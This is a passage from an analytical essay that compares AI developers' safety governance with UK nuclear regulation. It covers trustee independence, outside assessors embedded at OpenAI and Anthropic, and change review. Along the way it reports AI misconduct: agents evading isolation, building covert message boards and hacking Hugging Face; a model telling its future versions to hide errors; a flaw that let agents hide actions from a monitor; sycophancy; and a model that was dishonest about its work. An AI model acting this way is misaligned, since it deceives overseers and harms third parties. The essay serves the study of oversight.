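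None of the four is a director or employee of Anthropic, which says that its trustees have no financial stake in the company. ONR's test would allow Anthropic to pay them as trustees, but a very large fee could make a trustee reluctant to risk losing the position. The size of the fee is less widely reported than the trustees' lack of shares. Shah and Fontaine also run nonprofit organisations, and ONR would presumably want to know whether Anthropic gives either organisation money or hires it.

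Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to Anthropic's announcement of Fontaine's appointment. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have an equivalent of ONR's right to object to a committee member.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 and resigned later that year to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly, but ONR's test covers people who are *likely* to benefit, and a trustee discussing a job with the company fits that description before signing anything. Members of a nuclear safety committee must declare potential conflicts at the start of each meeting, and the minutes record them. Requiring former trustees to wait a year or two before joining Anthropic would be a simpler protection.

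The Trust is weaker on technical knowledge. Anthropic described it as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano, a founding trustee, left in 2024 to work for the US government and now sits on OpenAI's committee. Of the current four trustees, Stubbs is the closest to a technical specialist. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and UA.News reports that he has written about how hard it is to reproduce research done with AI, because models can answer the same question differently each time. He should be good at spotting weak evidence, but that doesn't mean he knows how a model might hide a capability during a test.

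Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be enough by the standard of LC 13(6), which asks for competence in the matters that a committee is likely to receive. The Trust's main job is to choose directors, so its members need to recognise a good director more than they need to evaluate a model. They are less well equipped for the other part of their role, which CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* describes as advising the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks.

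Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. ONR would not count either as independent, because both are directors. Narasimhan has useful experience from another regulated industry. According to Anthropic, he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. But two people are very few for the job, and neither has a background in AI research.

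### Power, time and staff

A reviewer can be independent and still have little influence. Anthropic's trustees have fewer financial ties than most members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but only the committee can halt a release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves.

Members of both bodies are short of time because they have other jobs. Kolter runs a university department, D'Angelo runs a company, Christiano has kept his government job, and Shah and Fontaine each run an organisation. Nuclear safety committee members are part-time too, but they can rely on other people's work. ONR expects the committee to have a secretariat that plans its papers well in advance, and the members usually review a safety case that an independent assessor has already examined in detail.

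The SSC has no known staff, which makes the shortage of time worse. According to Not For Private Gain, the Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the known hires work on grants and general operations. In September the Foundation still had no chief executive. A support agreement, which is not public, requires OpenAI Group to supply the Foundation with people and resources free of charge.

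OpenAI does not seem to have answered the criticism directly. The closest it has come is testimony in *Musk v. Altman* by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. Not For Private Gain quotes him as calling the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and OpenAI Group the part that "ensures safety". This is a reasonable answer about research, which the SSC does not need to do, but it does not explain how five part-time members can check what OpenAI Group tells them. OpenAI also did not respond when TechCrunch asked in September for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety after the summer's incidents.

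Borrowing staff from OpenAI Group would solve only part of the problem, because an analyst who expects to return to a product team has a reason to judge that team's work leniently. The Foundation could afford its own people. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, and ten or twenty specialists would cost a small fraction of that.

### What OpenAI's outside directors could enforce in November 2023

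On 17 November 2023 the board of the OpenAI nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three of the four directors behind the decision were outsiders without shares in OpenAI: D'Angelo; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The fourth was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist.

The directors had the legal power to do this, and Altman lost his job that day. But they gave the public and the staff very little explanation. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares was now in doubt. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley left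 the board, while D'Angelo stayed and later joined the SSC.

The outside members did win some concessions from Altman, who returned without a seat on the board and accepted an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the findings, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and their decision to remove him had not arisen from concerns about product safety. Altman then rejoined the board.

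So the directors could remove a chief executive but could not make the staff work for his replacement. For that they needed evidence they could show to people who were about to lose a lot of money, and the support of some senior employees. Passing a test of financial independence would not have helped.

The SSC's power to delay a model is narrower and probably easier to use. Using it doesn't require firing anyone, and few employees would resign over a two-week delay. A six-month halt shortly before a stock-market listing would be much more like November 2023, because staff and investors would again have a strong reason to resist.

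### Would a strict test exclude the experts?

Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, used to work for them, own their shares or sell them testing services. A committee that excluded all these people might be independent but unable to tell a good capability test from a bad one. The SSC's two technical specialists illustrate the problem, since one used to work for OpenAI and the other co-founded a company that tests models.

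Nuclear committees face a milder version of this problem and deal with it by mixing insiders and outsiders, so that no single member has to be both fully independent and fully expert. Insiders can explain how the plant works in practice, and outsiders can question it without worrying about promotion. LC 13 requires only one independent member out of seven, though Sizewell C proposed five out of ten. ONR wants internal members who, "despite their dependence on the licensee, feel able to offer challenge".

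An AI company could copy this, but doing so would cause trouble. A nuclear safety committee only advises, so it does little harm if some members depend on the company. The SSC can stop a release, and employees on it would be voting on their colleagues' work. Their votes might also affect the value of their own shares. OpenAI was probably right to take its staff off the committee once the committee could stop releases.

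Former employees are also a bigger problem in AI than in nuclear power. A retired nuclear engineer may have a pension from the licensee, but a researcher who left an AI company a few years ago may still own shares worth millions of dollars. The company could require the researcher to sell or give away the shares before joining the committee.

Finally, an AI company has no obvious sister company from which to borrow outside members. Its competitors employ plenty of experts, but they benefit when a rival's model is late, and neither company would want to share its secrets. Academics and government evaluators are better candidates, though there are few of them and several companies may want the same people.

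OpenAI could get closest to the nuclear arrangement by adding independent members to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which already includes company insiders and mostly advises management. The SSC could keep its power to halt a release and would receive advice that outsiders had helped write.

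## Who checks the safety argument besides the people who wrote it?

ONR expects independent safety assessors not to assess their own work, as do other European nuclear regulators. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to apply this rule to every important safety decision. But Anthropic has published several outside reviews of its risk reports, and in late 2026 both companies agreed to give outsiders internal access to check parts of their work.

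### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic separated authors from reviewers in a trial run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote an external one, and Anthropic published both with the report.

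The internal review came from Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR (2025) received an unredacted draft of the review, so METR could see which parts of the argument worried Anthropic's own staff. METR also got written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. The stress-testing team would satisfy ONR's rule against assessing one's own work, provided the reviewers did not work on the report. It is unclear whether the team reviews every later report.

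METR's review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows what an outsider can add. Anthropic had argued, partly on the basis of a survey of how its staff used the model, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". And it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

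METR still agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research. But that evidence was not a good reason to approve the argument itself, because Anthropic will presumably want to use a similar argument for a stronger model, when there may be no later evidence to support the conclusion.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the section, so it wrote a second review covering the changes, but it recommends reading the first review. METR also reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work (METR, 2026). Publishing both reviews is good practice because otherwise a developer could correct a weak argument and leave no record of having relied on it.

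The reviews come late, however. Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. METR published its reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November, about ten and twelve weeks later. In between, METR published a pre-release evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A nuclear assessor reports before the manager decides, but these reviews can do little more than improve the next report.

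Reviewers also need to check the systems a report describes, because even a careful reading won't reveal every problem. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and had to revise its previous assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. An outsider with only the previous report would have had little chance of noticing the gap either, because finding it required checking whether the filters were running.

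Anthropic's trustees can request an outside review of the August report. They had not done so when Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged them to request one next time. Since then, METR's reviews and a review of the chemical and biological chapter by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, have made such a request less urgent. The trustees' power would be more useful if Anthropic stopped arranging reviews itself.

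OpenAI does not seem to have published a safety case together with a named internal reviewer's objections to it. It does have a safety cases programme, and its Safety Advisory Group can review the results.

### How outsiders got inside

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. These testers often see only how a model responds to the tasks they give it. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, accepts that such "black-box" tests have been valuable, but its *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that testing for loss of control now requires examining a model's inner workings. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains that companies also used to bring in outsiders after training, shortly before launch, which was too late to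 see what had gone wrong during training or internal use.

An embedded assessor works inside the developer, with access to internal systems and staff. OpenAI tried this on a small scale from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. At a nuclear site, someone is supposed to check that the agreed fixes have worked. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

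OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. A few months earlier, METR had run a similar three-week exercise on Anthropic's monitoring and found new weaknesses there too, so neither company's staff had found every weakness in their own system.

In their investigation of the Hugging Face attack that summer, METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR (2026) says the two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. The investigators also made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI gave feedback. Nuclear assessors also send drafts to the managers concerned, which is a sensible way to catch errors. Letting the company comment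 on tone is harder to justify, since a softer tone can make a serious finding look minor without changing any facts.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. The negotiations were difficult. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR publicly proposed that developers should let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

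Anthropic announced its agreement a day later, on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

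Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the internal design of the models) remain off limits. Excluding architecture could matter a lot, because researchers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes down as it works, and some newer designs may do more of their reasoning in a form that nobody can read. METR could presumably still measure how readable a current model's reasoning is, but it would struggle to judge whether the next design will make that reasoning harder to read.

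Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. This resembles ONR's willingness to match scrutiny to the stakes, except that the tier appears to depend on the company's relationship with the evaluator as well as on the danger. For example, biological weapons are among the worst risks Anthropic considers, but the evaluators reviewing that chapter are in the lowest tier.

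Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice behind them. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell has a commercial interest in more auditing, but the small number of reviewers supports his point. Anthropic also chose METR, whereas banks do not choose their examiners.

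### OpenAI's first four embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with the organisations Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised them model checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that it and other companies signed in September.

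Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims in two stages:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
- Strong tests, including attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

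Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI can redact confidential information, even if it supports Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

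Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that her team rewrote a scoring program after a model learned to cheat it, Apollo would have to find the change in the code's history or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, and a careful assessor would want to check such a remark anyway, but it makes an awkward fact much harder to publish if nobody wrote it down.

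| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July 2026 | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two | Six | Six |
| Length | Three weeks | No end date reported | Four months |
| Subject | Monitoring of internal agents | Risks, incidents and practices across the company | Four claims about subversion |
| Access to staff | Some technical staff | Staff encouraged to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others on request |
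| Working conditions | Escorted, with OpenAI devices that never left the premises | Company laptops and office space | Working inside OpenAI on agreed models and periods |
| Redactions | Could not disclose them independently | Can dispute them publicly | Can explain their effect on the conclusions |

METR has a narrower task at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. According to Mowshowitz, METR had proposed a broader survey and wanted to analyse internal incidents. The narrower scope leaves a lot out. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI that week, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on a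 second assessment, which would cover monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training. This makes it the closest of the four to a nuclear assessor who asks whether the author chose the right questions. It will see safety case documents but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions.

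Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to fix problems. It will also publish some of what it learns. ONR would probably classify most of this work as advice. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work but welcomes it.

### How far this falls short of the pledge

Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the US public radio network NPR that the assessments were very narrow in scope, that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, republished by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She considers interviews important because employees tell assessors what they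 are missing.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. OpenAI has some reason for caution, because assessors who visit several developers could carry secrets between them. METR also disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

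These are good reasons to restrict some information, but they do not show that OpenAI kept Altman's pledge. An employee can ask a colleague a question without first checking a list. Mowshowitz seems right to conclude that OpenAI's programme is worthwhile but does not meet the pledge. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge.

No published account of the agreements seems to name anyone who would settle a dispute. METR can complain publicly about a redaction, which may embarrass the company but doesn't restore the text. A retired judge or a government evaluator with permission to read the redacted passages could decide whether each redaction was justified.

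The terms also don't appear to include a cooling-off period, which would prevent an assessor from taking a job with the developer soon after the assessment, or a former employee from assessing the developer too soon after leaving. People and companies in this field are closely connected. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but under ONR's test for committee members, the question would be whether an assessor is *likely* to benefit from the company under review.

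The biggest omission is that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Schuett's proposed internal audit function would check this. An internal auditor could take last month's release, list the reviews that company policy required, and check whether each took place, who carried it out, whether the reviewer had helped write the evidence, and what happened to any objections. This would be fairly cheap and require no expertise in reinforcement learning, and an auditor employed by OpenAI could read its Slack messages. Neither developer is known to have appointed one. METR's broader agreement at Anthropic covers company practices, so it may do some of this work there.

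### Did training reward subversion?

Apollo's claim about training shows what an assessor of an AI safety case has to do. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grader can therefore reward a model for subversion, which means undermining the controls on itself or on later models, without anyone intending it.

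Suppose a model has to repair a program within a time limit, and the monitoring software slows it down by logging every command. In a few attempts, the model switches off the logging, finishes sooner and scores higher. The grader checks only whether the program works, so training makes the model slightly more likely to switch off logging.

An assessor needs to see the model's attempts, with the score for each and any written reasoning. Otherwise the assessor is relying on whoever wrote the safety case, who may read the graders' code, find nothing that rewards switching off logs, and conclude that the claim is true. Apollo is due to receive the attempts, scores and reasoning, along with the relevant code and data, and will be able to query checkpoints from different stages of training.

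To tell whether training rewarded subversion, the assessor has to compare a subversive attempt's score, which may be low, with the scores of other attempts at the same task. If the attempts that switched off logging scored higher on average, and later checkpoints switch it off more often, training probably rewarded subversion on that task.

If a model subverts its controls in one attempt in 10,000, an assessor who reads 1,000 attempts at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no subversion. Reading 30,000 would reduce that to about 5%, but nobody has time to read so many. Apollo could start with the cases that OpenAI's monitor flagged, but it would miss whatever the monitor missed. Apollo will probably have to search with software, perhaps another AI model. It could test the search by hiding some known examples of subversion in the records and counting how many the software finds.

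An author might also misread an improvement. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against scheming before it acted. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. Rare but serious failures remained, and the model may have behaved better partly because it recognised the tests. An author who saw only the lower percentage might conclude that training discouraged subversion, even if some of the training had only taught the model when to be careful. Apollo would want to compare checkpoints from before and after such an intervention.

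OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol begin, during training, to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and misaligned behaviour from users. This behaviour deserves an independent check. Training may have rewarded the instructions, or they may have been a side effect of something else. To investigate, an assessor would look at the scores of the attempts in which Sol left them.

Apollo may have a conflict of its own. It helped OpenAI develop tests for scheming, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of Sol from July 2026. Apollo now has to judge whether strong tests bring out subversion. If OpenAI's argument relies on tests that Apollo designed, Apollo will partly be assessing its own work. It could give that part of the assessment to Transluce, or at least to staff who did not design the tests.

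An assessment that shows the claim to be false is a success, even if OpenAI dislikes the result. It fails if it could not have distinguished a true claim from a false one, which might happen if OpenAI selected the records, if the reasoning was missing from the most suspicious attempts, or if Apollo's search missed most of the examples it had planted. The worst outcome would be for Apollo to report "no evidence of subversion" after such a search and for OpenAI to cite this as confirmation. The independent adviser on the Nimrod aircraft gave similar false assurance by supporting a sign-off without reading the reports. Apollo's right to list the questions it could not assess provides some protection, provided that people read the list.

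### The dismissal of three safety researchers

An assessor depends on employees who are willing to point out problems. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked closely on safety. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Jasmine Wang co-led the safety cases programme. Balesni worked on alignment tests and on keeping models' written reasoning readable.

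The two sides give different accounts. OpenAI's security team was investigating a suspected leak about the internal design of its models. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that the team called in the three researchers in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on the METR investigation. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

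In a statement on 9 October, quoted by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details because the company generally keeps employment matters private. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

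The researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking anything. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Korbak says he followed OpenAI's policies as they stood during an unprecedented investigation. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for reading an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

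The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have proof that it cannot publish without revealing secrets or private information, and the researchers cannot easily disprove an accusation they have not seen in full.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to honour its promise of embedded assessors, keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations, and set clear rules on how staff may work with outsiders. OpenAI's research leaders replied that the company was finalising contracts with assessors, and agreed that the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable. A reply from the Safety and Security Committee would have been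 more reassuring, because the letter was partly a complaint about management.

ONR tells its inspectors to look for managers who encourage others to challenge and who support or recognise those who do, and for good communication about safety inside and outside the company. A company can still dismiss someone who challenges it, and an assessor who leaked its secrets could expect to lose the job. But when a company dismisses people known for challenging it, their colleagues will probably draw conclusions about what is safe to say, whatever the real reason was. Under ONR's approach, managers would have to counter that effect.

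Clear rules would help whichever account is true. The terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo the following month include a rule, but it is restrictive. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts an assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but if he is right, few of them will approach an assessor who has to tell the company first.

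## Which changes need a safety sign-off?

Under LC 22, a nuclear licensee classifies each change by how much harm it could do if the people responsible got it badly wrong, and this classification determines who reviews it. AI developers mostly decide what to review by how capable a model is and whether they are about to release it. Two failures at OpenAI began in other ways, one with a routine update to ChatGPT in April 2025 and the other with the restart of some internal tests in July 2026.

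### What counts as a change to an AI system

An AI developer can change a system by editing a paragraph of text, so other people may have less time to notice the change than they would at a power station, where modifications usually involve ordering parts and sending in contractors.

Training changes the model itself. A large training run produces a new model, a fine-tune adjusts an existing one, and each checkpoint along the way differs slightly from the last. A developer can also change the model's setting, which includes its tools, its internet access, the filters and monitors applied to it, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything). Because a safety case covers a system in one setting, changing the setting can undermine the safety case even if the model stays the same.

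Removing a model's system prompt and supporting software for an internal test needs safety review even if the change looks minor, because it can make the model much less safe. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how readily a model tried to compromise the computers around it during a hacking test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and supporting software. OpenAI changed both at once, so we can't tell how much the prompt contributed.

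Network changes can also affect safety. On 20 September 2026, a model in training reached the internet because the system that looks up web addresses was misconfigured. OpenAI had already warned, in its report on the July attack, that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from someone changing a system that did not look relevant to security. ONR has a similar concern about licensees splitting projects into small modifications.

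Sometimes a safeguard weakens without anyone deciding that it should, as in the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. A sign-off procedure cannot catch a change that nobody knows about, so a company also needs people who check for such changes.

### What triggers a review now

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies typically specify testing a model before deployment, during training and after deployment. These are stages in a model's life, but a change to its tools or prompt can come at any point.

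OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers some changes to existing models. Its examples include letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and adding significant new features, if the change makes an earlier report on capabilities or safeguards outdated. The table combines the framework with the rules OpenAI added in 2026. SAG stands for Safety Advisory Group.

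| Change | What triggers a review at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Large reinforcement learning run | Safety documentation before the run continues, under guidelines from September 2026 |
| New checkpoint during training | Monitoring and tests; no known separate sign-off |
| Start of internal use | A safety review |
| Public release of a new frontier model | A safety review, by the SAG under the 2025 framework |
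| New tools or internet access | SAG review if earlier reports no longer apply |
| Fine-tune or minor update | SAG review if capabilities rise unexpectedly |
| New system prompt | Not named as a trigger |
| Weaker safeguard | SAG review if the earlier report on safeguards no longer applies |
| Restart after an anomaly | Decided case by case in summer 2026; no known general rule |

Several of these triggers depend on someone noticing that a report is out of date or that capabilities have risen. The team making the change is the most likely to notice, but also the most likely to want to proceed. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes OpenAI's plan for automated tests that could keep up with frequent updates. These tests would help with capabilities the company already knows how to measure.

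The newer Frontier Governance Framework has a broader trigger. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. This is closer to the nuclear approach because it depends on what has changed. But a requirement to revise a report doesn't require anyone to approve the change. OpenAI also writes that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which leaves it free to decide when.

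Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment after either a roughly fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently the company uses it, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The second trigger was a sensible way to stop many small changes from adding up to a large one without review.

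Version 3 relies more on periodic Risk Reports, and the older triggers may no longer apply. It also dropped a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Periodic reports suit gradual change better than sudden changes, such as a team giving a model internet access the week after a report comes out.

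According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the main stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks in 2026 and told TechCrunch that the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. The delay shows that Anthropic can still hold back a training run, but not which changes would require it to do so.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began withdrawing the update the next day.

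OpenAI described its review of a model update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update did well in automated tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured flattery. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name flattery. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good results, launched the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

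The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought these changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The Preparedness Framework probably worked as written here. Flattery is not one of the three kinds of capability it tracks, and a more agreeable GPT-4o was no better at hacking or biology. Reviewers grading the change by consequence would have asked what might happen if the main model in a product with about 500 million weekly users started encouraging people's worst ideas. Even a low rate of harm would affect many people.

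But a higher grade alone might not have stopped the launch, because the testers had already said that the model felt slightly off. At a nuclear site, an assessor's significant finding stays open until somebody answers it. The testers' comment was too vague to be a good finding, but OpenAI could have waited a few days while they worked out what they meant.

OpenAI promised afterwards to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch even when the evidence is qualitative. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over such problems. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). This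 decision was easier than the one about GPT-4o because this time the company's tests had measured the problem.

### The decisions before the Hugging Face attack

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It meant to keep the agents (copies of a model working on tasks with tools) apart from each other and, in many cases, off the internet. On 12 May one agent started a message board by leaving a note for others in an internal store of software packages. By 26 May some agents had also found a way onto the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does not mention any pause in training as a result.

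On 27 June, staff investigated a suspicious scan of the internal network. They traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They still advised that the test could continue.

The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

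By 8 July agents had found a new way onto the internet and built another message board. They attacked Hugging Face over the following days. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, after a further alert.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's account, published on 26 August, that the company had missed, and failed to act on, several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood,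 to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report therefore left out the decisions made in May and June.

### Would a hold point have helped?

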